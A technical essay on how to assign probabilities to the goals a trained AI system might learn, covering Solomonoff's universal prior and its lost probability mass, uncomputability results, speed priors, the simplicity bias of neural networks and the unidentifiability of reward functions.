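Choquet integral of *f* = ∫ ν(*f* ≥ *b*) d*b*, from 0 to infinity.

Suppose a system with goal A is worth 10 to its developer and one with goal B is worth 4. Every outcome in the core is worth at least 4, so the first 4 units of value have weight one. The next 6 have weight 0.625, because only A is worth more than 4. The integral is therefore 4 + 6 × 0.625 = 7.75, which is also the expected value when B is assigned all the lost mass. Dividing the weights by their total gives 8.29 instead, and the termination reading gives 7.25 if having no goal is worth nothing.

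If the lowest possible reward is zero, the termination and worst-case readings give an agent's policies the same values, because the worst continuation is to receive nothing from then on. Otherwise, the best action can depend on the reading. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. Always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3 if termination means no more reward, but 4/3 on the worst-case reading, where the rewards after a program stops are unknown but never below 1.

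For goals, the core allows for programs that don't settle what the system wants. If B is the dangerous goal, a cautious developer could plan for its highest probability in the core, 37.5%. But Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance by itself does not justify assuming the worst, and they know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. As an alternative to Solomonoff's method, the essay suggests normalizing each semimeasure in the mixture separately and then adjusting their weights.

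### Lost mass as a useful feature or a formal necessity

Campbell argues that normalizing discards something valuable, the probability that a sequence will end. A predictor that uses *M* can assign a probability to each of three outcomes: the next bit is 0, it is 1, or there are no more bits. Solomonoff's normalized version gives ending a probability of zero, so a predictor that uses it can never learn that a sequence is about to end. Campbell borrows an example from the computer scientist Chris Wallace, in which a process prints data about the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to anticipate that stop. Campbell adds that no real process is certain to continue forever, given what physicists expect to happen to the universe.

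A goal might also be undefined in situations unlike those in training, and the lost mass could then represent goals with gaps. However, under *M*, a goal with a single gap is undefined on every later history, so this description does not fit a goal that is undefined only when there is no coin.

Sterkenburg sees the lost mass as mainly a formal requirement for a universal prior that an algorithm can approximate from below. Sterkenburg also finds the termination reading odd, because the theory is claimed to be able to encode any prediction problem as a sequence of bits, which could then include the end of the universe.

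If Sterkenburg is right, the lost mass carries no information about training, and a comparison between goals should not depend on how we treat it. This seems the safest assumption for an argument about goals, because none of the other readings comes with evidence that programs that stop correspond to anything in a neural network. An argument whose conclusion depends on which row of the table above we use therefore needs a separate reason for choosing that row.

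### Predicting selected bits

One mathematical result does favour Solomonoff's normalization. If a whole sequence comes from a computable probability distribution, the predictions of *M* converge to the true probabilities with or without normalization. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might copy the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Labelling images is similar, since the labels follow from the images but the images may follow no simple rule.

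Suppose a computable function looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next one or declines to. "Universal Prediction of Selected Bits" proves that if the function makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong, the normalized prior's probability for each predicted bit, given the bits before it, converges to one. The unnormalized prior can fail to converge even when the rule is just that every second bit copies the one before it.

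The failure occurs on sequences where much of the weight repeatedly belongs to programs that stop. To build an opening for such a sequence, we choose a number *n* and approximate *M* from below. Whenever adding some bit to the opening would give a string with weight above 2^(−*n*), we add the other bit instead. Each addition uses up at least 2^(−*n*) of the weight, so the process ends, and both continuations of the final opening have weight of at most 2^(−*n*). A program that contains *n* can follow the same steps and print the opening, so the opening itself has weight of at least about 2^(−*K*(*n*)). For *n* = 100, the continuations have less than 2^(−85) of the opening's weight, up to a constant factor. Lattimore and colleagues join openings of this kind together, then double every bit so that the sequence follows the copying rule.

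Even on these sequences, a predictor that only compares the two possible next bits does equally well with either prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct bit has a conditional weight of 0.3, the wrong bit has 0.001 and the rest is lost. Normalization raises the probability of the correct bit from 30% to 99.7%, but the odds stay at 300 to 1. Lattimore and colleagues note that the unnormalized prior can still be used to predict in this way, though its probabilities never converge to one.

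The theorem is therefore a reason to normalize when we need the probability of a goal's next verdict, but it adds nothing to an argument that uses only the odds between the two possible verdicts. It also does not settle the odds between openings that differ earlier, such as 00 and 10, where Solomonoff's method and division give different results. The proof gives no rate of convergence and does not cover rules that hold only with some probability.

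Lattimore and colleagues call Solomonoff's normalization the most attractive one but acknowledge that it is not unique. Averaging all computable probability measures instead gives a total of one from the start and has an advantage in convergence. *M* converges to the true probabilities with probability one, which still allows it to fail on a set of sequences with probability zero. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (2007) shows that some universal semimeasures fail on certain sequences that pass every algorithmic test of randomness for the true distribution, while the average over computable measures converges on every sequence that passes.

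## Estimating weights that cannot be computed

The machines in the last two sections had only a few programs, so we could work out every weight by hand. On a universal machine, no algorithm can compute the weights, and scaling them to sum to one makes them even harder to estimate. To tell whether goal A outweighs goal B, we must therefore rely on bounds or use a different prior.

### A sequence that defies every prediction

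Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm can compute *M*, the universal prior for growing sequences. If one could, we could build a sequence one bit at a time by checking how *M* divides the weight of the opening so far. We would write 0 if a next bit of 1 gets more than half of that weight, and 1 otherwise. Each bit we write gets at most half of the weight, so an opening of *t* bits has weight at most 2^(−*t*).

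These instructions are themselves a program for the sequence. If the program has 1,000 bits, including the algorithm for *M*, coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−1,000), so every opening of the sequence has at least that much weight. But the opening of 1,001 bits has a weight of at most 2^(−1,001), which is a contradiction.

If the algorithm computed *M* only to within an error we chose, we could still pick bits that each get at most 60% of the weight, as in the earlier proof that no computable prior is universal, and we would reach the contradiction after 1,357 bits. The same proof works for Solomonoff's normalization, because normalizing never lowers an opening's weight.

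### How hard each version is to compute

Some uncomputable values are easier to estimate than others. An algorithm can approach *M* from below. Other values are only limit computable, which means an algorithm's guesses converge but may move up or down. Leike and Hutter describe this as an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) points out that approaching a value from below gives lower bounds, while guesses that merely converge give no bounds.

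The table puts Leike and Hutter's results in plain words. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

| Prior | Weight of an opening | Probability of the next bits, given an opening |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | An algorithm can approach it from below | Guesses converge, with unknown error |
| Solomonoff's normalization | Guesses converge, with unknown error | Guesses converge, with unknown error |
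| Measure mixture | No algorithm's guesses converge; with a halting oracle, one could approach it from above | Guesses converge only with a halting oracle, and with unknown error |
| Normalized measure mixture | Guesses converge only with a halting oracle, and with unknown error | Guesses converge only with a halting oracle, and with unknown error |

Normalizing the prior so that its probabilities sum to one makes it harder to compute. Solomonoff's normalization divides the weight of each possible next bit by the combined weight of both. Whenever an algorithm finds more weight for one bit, its estimate for the other falls, so the estimates can now fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts a limit-computable prior would not simply average all the limit-computable measures. Hutter's results show that this average would not be limit computable.

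The measure mixture is harder because it drops every program that eventually stops printing, and no finite amount of output shows that a program will print forever. Leike and Hutter's proof that the mixtures are this hard covers only universal machines constructed for the proof. For each number *n*, such a machine can have a program that prints *n* + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program number *n* on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another zero each time it halts. This program prints forever only if program *n* halts on every input.

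The rest of the machine treats zeros and ones symmetrically. The mixture therefore gives the opening of *n* + 1 ones and a zero more weight than the opening of *n* + 1 zeros and a one if program *n* halts on every input, and the same weight if it doesn't. An algorithm whose guesses converged to the mixture could be used to make guesses that converge on which programs halt on every input, and no algorithm can do that. The proof leaves open whether the mixture is equally hard to estimate on every universal machine.

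### Why a provisional ratio can reverse

An argument that uses only the ratio of A's weight to B's does not need the total, but it still needs both weights. An algorithm can approach each weight from below, as it can Ω, but it cannot approach the ratio this way, because its estimate of the ratio falls whenever it finds another program for B.

Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm can approach the probability of the next bits, *M*(*xy*)/*M*(*x*), from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed. We could then write ones until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 passes 0.5, write a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones ends, because *M*'s predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, including one that has only ones from some point on. The resulting sequence is computable, but *M* gives each 0 in it a probability below one half.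 This contradicts the convergence, so the algorithm can't exist.

A similar argument shows that no algorithm can approach the ratio of weights *m*(A)/*m*(B) from below for every pair of goals A and B printed as tables. Swapping A and B would give upper bounds too, so the algorithm could compute every ratio to any accuracy. If we held B fixed, it would then give every goal's weight as a multiple of B's. Scaled down, those multiples would form a computable universal prior, and Hutter proves that no such prior exists, even if its total is allowed to be less than one.

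A provisional ratio can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose that after a year of computation, the programs found for A have a combined weight of 0.1 and those for B have 0.0001, so A leads by 1,000 to 1. If a two-bit program that has been running all year then prints B, B's weight rises to 0.2501 and B leads by 2.5 to 1.

### A certificate that A is ahead

We can rule out such a reversal by keeping track of the programs that have not finished. Let *a* and *b* be the weights found so far for A and B. Let *u* be the unsettled weight, which is one minus the combined weight of all programs that have halted or that someone has proved will never halt. At worst for A, all the unsettled weight belongs to B. So A certainly outweighs B once

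*a* > *b* + *u*,

and the odds of A over B are then at least *a*/(*b* + *u*). This is the same reasoning that gave a range of odds for the lost mass, but *u* also includes programs that will eventually print something.

On the four-program machine, where 0 and 111 print A, 10 prints B and 110 loops, the bounds might develop like this:

| What has happened | *a* | *b* | *u* | Provisional odds of A | Guaranteed odds of A |
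|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 0 and 10 have halted | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Program 111 has also halted | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.67 to 1 |
| Someone has proved that 110 loops | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

A's lead becomes certain in the second row. In the year-long computation above, *u* stayed at or above 0.25, so *b* + *u* was always more than *a* and the 1,000 to 1 lead never became certain.

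On a universal machine, we may never get the certificate. If nobody proves that any program loops, *u* falls towards the total weight of the programs that never halt, 1 − Ω. If that weight is 0.2 and A's true lead is 0.1, we could wait forever. Proofs about particular programs help, as does ignoring programs that could not print B, but no method works for every program.

We also can't know in advance how quickly *u* will fall. Suppose a formula gave, for each *n*, a time by which *u* would be within 2^(−*n*) of its final value. Running all programs for that long would give Ω to the same accuracy, and we could then decide the halting problem. The longest running time among halting programs of *n* bits therefore grows faster than any computable function of *n*, so a long period without new results does not show that little weight is left to find.

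The search argument that showed *K* to be uncomputable also limits how small we can prove a goal's weight to be. Suppose a reliable method could show that particular goals weigh less than 2^(−1,100). A program could apply the method to all goals in parallel and print the first one shown to weigh so little. With the figures used earlier for *K*, this program would be about 1,021 bits long, so the goal it printed would weigh at least 2^(−1,021), contradicting the method's result.

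A certificate that A outweighs B also shows that B weighs less than *a*. If A weighs less than 2^(−1,100), no certificate of this kind can show that it outweighs any other goal. The exact limit depends on the machine and the method, but 1,100 bits is only about 140 characters of text, and the goals of a real system could easily need more. To compare such goals, we would need a proof about the machine itself, for example that every program for B has its own shorter counterpart for A.

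### Why compressed file sizes do not settle the order

Compressing the descriptions of two goals and comparing the file sizes can rank the goals in the wrong order, because a compressed file gives only an upper bound on *K*. If A's reward table compresses to 5,000 bits, a program made of the decompressor and the file prints A, so *K*(A) is at most 5,000 plus a constant. Suppose B's table compresses to a million bits because its numbers look random, but a 2,000-bit program generates all of them from a short seed. If no program much shorter than 5,000 bits prints A, then B is simpler by about 3,000 bits, although its compressed file is 200 times larger.

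To show that A is simpler than B, we would need a lower bound on *K*(B). The search argument applies again, so no reliable method can prove that any particular goal has a complexity above some fixed limit. Most long strings have high complexity, as Shen's count showed, but we can infer little from this about a particular goal that someone chose because it was interesting.

Another option is to treat the compressor as the definition of simplicity and give each goal a weight of 2 to the power of minus its file size. These weights are computable, and their total is at most one if the files are self-delimiting. The comparison between A and B is then definite, but it applies only to that compressor. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about work by Mingard and colleagues. They studied simplicity in neural networks using Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens repeated patterns, as a stand-in for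 *K*. Sterkenburg thinks their findings may be significant but sees little use in treating this particular measure as a proxy for a universal one.

### Computable substitutes

The most direct substitute for *M* limits the programs it counts. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a version that includes only programs up to a maximum length, stops each one after a fixed number of steps and cuts off its output at a fixed length. The weights still do not form a proper measure because some programs stop early, so the paper also defines a normalized version. As the limits rise, the unnormalized weights approach *M* from below, but the rate is not known.

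Speed priors replace the fixed time limit with a gradual penalty on running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies two of them. *S*Kt divides each program's usual weight of 2^(−length) by its running time. *S*Fast, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, divides a weight of about 2^(−2 × length) by running time, so it also penalizes length twice as heavily.

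These priors can disagree about which goal gets more weight. Suppose the only program for A has 10 bits and takes 2^20 steps (about a million), while the only program for B has 15 bits and takes 32 steps. Weighting by length alone gives A 32 times as much weight as B. *S*Kt gives B 1,024 times as much weight as A, and *S*Fast gives B 32 times as much. With a fixed limit of 1,000 steps, A gets no weight. An argument that uses one of these priors needs evidence about how strongly training penalizes slow computation.

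| Substitute | Computable? | Proper measure? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* with fixed limits | Yes | Only after normalization | Any pattern that needs a longer program or more time |
| *S*Kt | Yes, in doubly exponential time | No | Guaranteed learning of patterns that take more than polynomial time |
| *S*Fast | Yes, in exponential time | No | The same, and any known guarantee for random sequences |
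| Network trained to imitate *M* | Yes | Yes | Reliable predictions for any particular rare pattern |

Speed priors solve one problem with the certificate by making the unsettled weight fall at a known rate. Programs that take more than *t* steps add at most 1/*t* to any goal's weight under *S*Kt. But this rate is so slow that comparing two goals with weights near 2^(−100) would require running programs for about 2^100 steps.

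Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate either prior to within a small percentage in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length. Their proof uses another defiant sequence. They first show that a predictor using *S*Kt makes few errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, with the number of errors growing only as the logarithm of the length. If a fast approximation existed, a fast program could use it to print a sequence that contradicts every prediction the approximation makes. This is impossible, because the approximation would also have to make few errors on that sequence. The proof does not rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

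A 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time and is a proper measure. According to Filan and colleagues, the user must fix limits on time and complexity in advance, and the method's guarantee covers only patterns within those limits.

### Networks that imitate Solomonoff prediction

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs. They used a universal language with seven instructions, ran each program for 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols. A network's predicted probabilities always add up to one, so the researchers trained the networks towards the normalized prior. They say they can't guarantee that the networks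 are as universal as the ideal predictor.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small training error can worsen a network's predictions. They measure the training error by η, the average number of extra bits the network would need to encode a sequence drawn from the ideal prior. Averaged over all data sources by prior weight, the network's total squared prediction error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most about 0.7η. For a single source with complexity *K*, the excess can be about η × 2^*K*, and they prove that infinitely many sources reach this level, up to a constant factor.

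Suppose an opening has probability 2^(−30), about one in a billion, and someone replaces the network's next prediction after it with a coin flip. This adds at most 2^(−30) bits to η, because the opening is so rare. A network with an error of 0.001 bits could therefore make about a million coin-flip predictions in a row on a sequence that begins this way.

Dividing the probability of this opening by 1,000 would add less than a hundred-millionth of a bit to η. By the same calculation, a network could predict almost perfectly on average and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about the odds between two rare goals. Li and Teng show that training on more examples from a neglected family of sources gives better guarantees for that family, but this also changes the prior the network learns, and therefore the odds we wanted to estimate.

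### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's prior give incompatible answers to two objections. The first is that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two machines' normalized priors give positive probability to the same events, and a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the predictions of such priors converge, except on a set of sequences with probability zero.

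The second objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they need not converge. In Neth's example, the coin-flip measure gives probability zero to an endless string of zeros, while a second measure gives it probability one. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it a probability of 1. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

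Defenders of a universal prior can therefore keep convergence and accept a prior that nobody can use, or use an approximation and accept that the choice of machine may always matter. They could allow only approximations that agree about which events are possible, but these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was meant to avoid.

Neth adds that normalizing the prior makes it satisfy the probability axioms but weakens the appeal to approximation, because an algorithm's estimates of the normalized prior may get worse before they get better.

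One could reply that an approximation is only a tool for reporting one's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could hold such probabilities, but doubts that a physical agent can.

Convergence helps little with an argument about learned goals, because such an argument compares the weights of goals before anyone has observed the trained system. At that stage, even the uncomputable priors for two machines can assign very different odds to the same goals.

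### What an uncomputable ideal is good for

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the universal prior could be a "gold standard" for prediction methods even though nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg compares this view to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers study standards of rationality that limited reasoners cannot meet but can try to approximate. Leike and Hutter also see such models as answers to the question of how to learn in theory, but they require that an ideal be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. *M* and Solomonoff's normalization meet this condition, but the measure mixtures fail it on the machines that Leike and Hutter constructed.

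Sterkenburg doubts that approximation helps much, because someone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop improving it and make a prediction. If an algorithm makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and therefore not universal. If no algorithm does, the procedure is not within practical reach.

Every computable method of prediction also counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, because we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which the only program that runs is the one for that method. Calling a learning system an approximation therefore gives us no specific information about it. We also can't use the ideal to choose a machine or to decide which approximations are better in the short term. Sterkenburg recommends studying the actual biases of a learning method instead, and this seems right for arguments about goals, because they concern what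 real training does.

We can still prove some things about an uncomputable prior. If someone finds a 10-bit program for goal A, then A weighs at least 1/1,024. The weights sum to less than one, so fewer than 1,024 goals can weigh that much, and A outweighs all the rest of an infinite list. We can't always tell whether a particular rival B is among the goals that A outweighs.

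## Passing from a network's parameters to its behaviour to its goals

Developers give a neural network random starting parameters and adjust them, rather than choosing a goal by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine. People may describe the resulting system's behaviour as pursuing a goal. A probability distribution over parameters determines a distribution over behaviours, because each setting of the parameters produces exactly one behaviour. Getting from behaviours to a distribution over goals is harder, because many goals fit the same behaviour.

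### From parameters to functions

Developers usually draw a network's starting parameters from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution, and either one is a proper probability measure. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function from inputs to outputs that the network then computes. The probability of a function *f* is the probability of drawing parameters that produce it:

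P(*f*) = ∫ *p*(θ) dθ, over all parameter settings θ for which the network computes *f*,

where *p* is the density of the starting distribution.

Suppose a network in the corridor has only two parameters, *w* and *b*. Its input *x* is 1 if the coin is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and it moves right whenever *wx* + *b* is positive. Its four possible policies are to always go right, always go left, follow the coin or avoid the coin. If *w* and *b* are independent draws from the same Gaussian centred on zero, the point (*w*, *b*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The lines *b* = 0 and *w* + *b* = 0 divide the plane into two sectors of 135 degrees, where the network ignores the coin, and two of 45 degrees, where it follows or avoids the coin. "Always right" therefore has probability 3/8 and "follow the coin" has probability 1/8, even though nobody designed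 the distribution to favour simple policies.

None of the three failures occurs here. The probabilities add up to one, and no probability is lost, because an ordinary network performs a fixed number of calculations and then gives an answer. Anyone can estimate the probabilities by drawing parameters many times and counting how often each function appears, although this won't work for very unlikely functions.

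The starting parameters and the random order of the data determine the result of a training run, so a proper distribution over them also gives a proper distribution over trained networks (if we count a crashed run as an outcome). This holds whether or not training favours simplicity, and researchers still have to find out which functions training favours.

### The simplicity-bias bound

The first evidence came from research on maps in general. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied what happens when random inputs go into a computable map, such as the rules by which a sequence of RNA letters folds into a shape. They proposed that the probability of an output *x* is at most about

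2^(−*aC*(*x*) − *b*),

where *C*(*x*) is an estimate of complexity based on data compression, and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*.

Their argument adapts the coding theorem. Someone who knows the map can run it on every input and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard prefix-free code built from that table gives *x* a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(*x*) bits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 has a codeword of about 11 bits. The codeword, the map and a fixed decoder together describe *x*, so if the map takes few bits to describe, every likely output must be simple. Replacing true complexity with a compressor's estimate assumes that the two are close, which is false for outputs like the digits of π.

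Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several systems. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes accounted for half of all sequences, and the bound fitted well. A map based on a random matrix, which takes many bits to describe, also produced some outputs far more often than others, but it did not favour simple ones.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied the idea to neural networks, treating the parameters as the map's inputs and the functions as its outputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep networks, along with protein structures and models of financial markets, among the systems in which researchers have observed the bias.

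The bound has two limitations that matter for arguments about goals. It is an upper bound, so a simple output can also be rare. As Dingle and colleagues point out, complex outputs can still be more likely as a group than simple ones because there are so many of them.

### When the bias is strong enough

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured both effects in a small network. The network takes seven bits as input, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions that assign 0 or 1 to each. The researchers sampled the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times and estimated the complexity of each resulting function with Lempel-Ziv compression.

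When the parameters came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its estimated complexity. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^*K*, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any given complexity level. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually produced one of them.

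Weights of 2^(−*aK*) have an infinite total over an infinite list for any *a* below 1, but their total over 2^128 functions is finite however weak the bias. Dingle and colleagues estimate *a* by dividing log₂ of the number of outputs by the greatest complexity, so the bound for the most complex outputs equals the average probability.

The strength of the bias still affects the odds between classes. Suppose *K* runs from 1 to 128 and the number of functions doubles with each extra bit. The functions with *K* of 64 or less then have a combined probability of 50% at *a* = 1, 1.2% at *a* = 0.9, and about one in four billion at *a* = 0.5.

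Mingard and colleagues then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all of them right. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit that data. With a standard deviation of 1, the network most often learned a function simpler than the true one. With a standard deviation of 8, it typically learned a more complex one and made many more errors on the other 64 inputs when the true function was simple.

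The researchers explain this with Bayes' theorem. If the data rule out every function that makes a mistake, then

P(*f* given the data) = P(*f*) / P(data)

for each function that fits. Dividing by P(data) does not change the odds between two such functions. In the two-parameter network, training with the coin always on the right leaves "always right" and "follow the coin", and the odds between them stay at 3 to 1.

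Real training does not follow this rule exactly. Suppose we train the two-parameter network by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and stop as soon as the network goes right. With *x* = 1, each nudge raises *w* and *b* equally. Half of the starting points already go right, and these split 3 to 1 in favour of "always right". The other half move until *w* + *b* is just above zero and split evenly, so the overall odds of "always right" are 5 to 3. If training continues, *b* keeps rising and "always right" becomes almost certain.

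All three distributions are proper, but they give different odds. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the Bayesian rule as a good first approximation to ordinary training and leaves functions with continuous outputs to later research. When probabilities span 38 orders of magnitude, a good first approximation can still rank two particular functions in the wrong order.

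### Flat measures over unbounded parameters

The total can be infinite if we replace the starting distribution with plain volume and put no limit on the parameters. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weight into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 does not change the network's function.

For example, suppose a network has one ReLU unit with a positive incoming weight *u* and an outgoing weight *v*. It computes *uvx* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise, so only the product *uv* matters. The settings with a product between 1 and 1.1 form a strip that is 0.1/*u* high at each *u*. Each doubling of *u* adds the same area, 0.1 × ln 2 or about 0.07, so the strip has infinite area even though it keeps getting thinner.

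The sectors in the two-parameter example also have infinite area, and the odds between them depend on the cutoff, as they do for infinite lists. If *w* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, the odds of "always right" against "follow the coin" are 3 to 1. Widening the range of *w* to between −10 and 10 lowers the odds to 1.1 to 1, while widening the range of *b* instead raises them to 39 to 1. The developer's starting distribution is a better choice than any of these cutoffs because it is a fact about the training run.

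Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, encountered infinite volumes in practice. Some pixels were never used in a set of handwritten digit images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images. They avoided the problem by measuring volume with the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights.

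### How likely a trained network is

Researchers have estimated how likely a random draw of parameters is to land near a trained network and behave almost exactly as it does. They start at the trained parameters, move in a random direction, and find the distance *r* at which the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small cutoff. By repeating this in many directions, they estimate the size of the region around the trained parameters where the network's behaviour stays nearly the same.

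With *n* parameters, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of *r*^*n*, so the estimate is very sensitive to rare directions. If *n* is 31 million, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A handful of random directions will almost certainly miss those in which the region extends furthest, so the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using information from the training algorithm to sample more often from the flatter directions, where changing the parameters has less effect.

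"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" measures the region of parameter space around a trained network in which networks behave similarly. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it estimates that randomly chosen parameters have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that region. The paper also compares two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. Both fit their training data, but one was also trained to do badly on a held-out set of images. That version had the smaller region, which supports the idea that functions that generalize well take up more of parameter space.

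These estimates are proper probabilities, but they are too rough for most comparisons between goals. A 1% error in Pythia's exponent would change the estimated probability by a factor of 10^3,600,000, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. Each estimate also covers only one region of parameter space, and distant regions may produce the same behaviour.

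How closely volume matches the results of training is also uncertain. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample networks exactly in proportion to their starting probability and fit to the data. They find it more plausible that this proportionality holds between separate low-error regions but not within each one. They suggest measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces that behaviour.

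### Many rewards behind one policy

Once we have a distribution over policies, we still need to turn it into a distribution over goals. Write *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, and let a reward *t* steps away count γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. Three changes to the reward function leave the best policies the same:

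- Positive scaling: *R*′ = *cR*, for any *c* above zero.
- Adding a constant: *R*′ = *R* + *c*, for any *c*.
- Potential shaping: *R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ assigns any number to each state.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the first two have no effect on optimal policies in any environment where runs never end. But in the corridor, a run stops when the agent reaches either end, so an extra point per step would encourage the agent to keep wandering.

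Potential shaping works because the added terms cancel. An agent gets γΦ(*s*′) for arriving in a state and loses Φ(*s*′) one step later for leaving it, which counts as γΦ(*s*′) after discounting. For example, if γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets 9 points for entering cell 4 and loses 10 for leaving it. From cell 3, the path to the coin is worth 9 + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = 0.9, the same as without the extra terms. The best policy is still to go to the coin, even though the new reward function seems to be about cell 4.

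*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar that shows how far behaviour can narrow down the reward. The theorem applies to an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the action's long-run value. Two reward functions give such an agent the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping (averaged over the possible next states). Scaling the reward changes the policy, because larger rewards make this agent choose the best action more consistently.

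Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar theorem for rewards that also depend on the next state. Such rewards can also move between the possible next states as long as the average stays the same. They show that optimal behaviour reveals even less about the reward because, except in an environment with one state and two actions, two reward functions can have the same best policies but give different rankings of the others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

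Reward functions that always lead to the same behaviour form an equivalence class. Each member gives the observed behaviour the same probability, so no amount of that behaviour can change the odds between them. Skalse and Abate also prove that preferring certain rewards, such as simple ones, does not remove the ambiguity. If two rewards fit the same behaviour but have different consequences in some application, any rule that picks one gives the wrong answer when the other is the true reward.

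Amin and Singh distinguish uncertainty about goals that experiments can resolve from uncertainty that they can't. Moving the coin, for example, distinguishes "touch the coin" from "reach the right end". But no experiment can distinguish a coin worth 1 point from a coin worth 10 if nothing else earns points and the agent always acts optimally. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, since every policy is optimal under it.

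### Why no proper prior treats equivalent rewards alike

No proper prior over reward functions can be invariant to all of scaling, shifting and shaping, though this invariance may seem a natural way to treat equivalent reward functions equally.

A proper prior can't stay the same when we add 1 to every reward, because a particular reward would then be as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on. Doubling every reward causes the same problem for the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, unless the prior gives all its probability to a reward of zero everywhere. Adding a constant changes that prior too.

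We can undo any of these transformations or apply one after another, so they form a group. The group is non-compact, which here means it can move a reward function arbitrarily far. Rotations of a circle, by contrast, form a compact group because turning far enough returns every point to its start. There is therefore a uniform distribution over directions, which is why the directions in the two-parameter network had definite probabilities.

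### A choice between two actions

Limiting the rewards to a finite range makes a flat prior proper, but the range can determine the answer. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂. If each reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, and action 1 is better in half of it.

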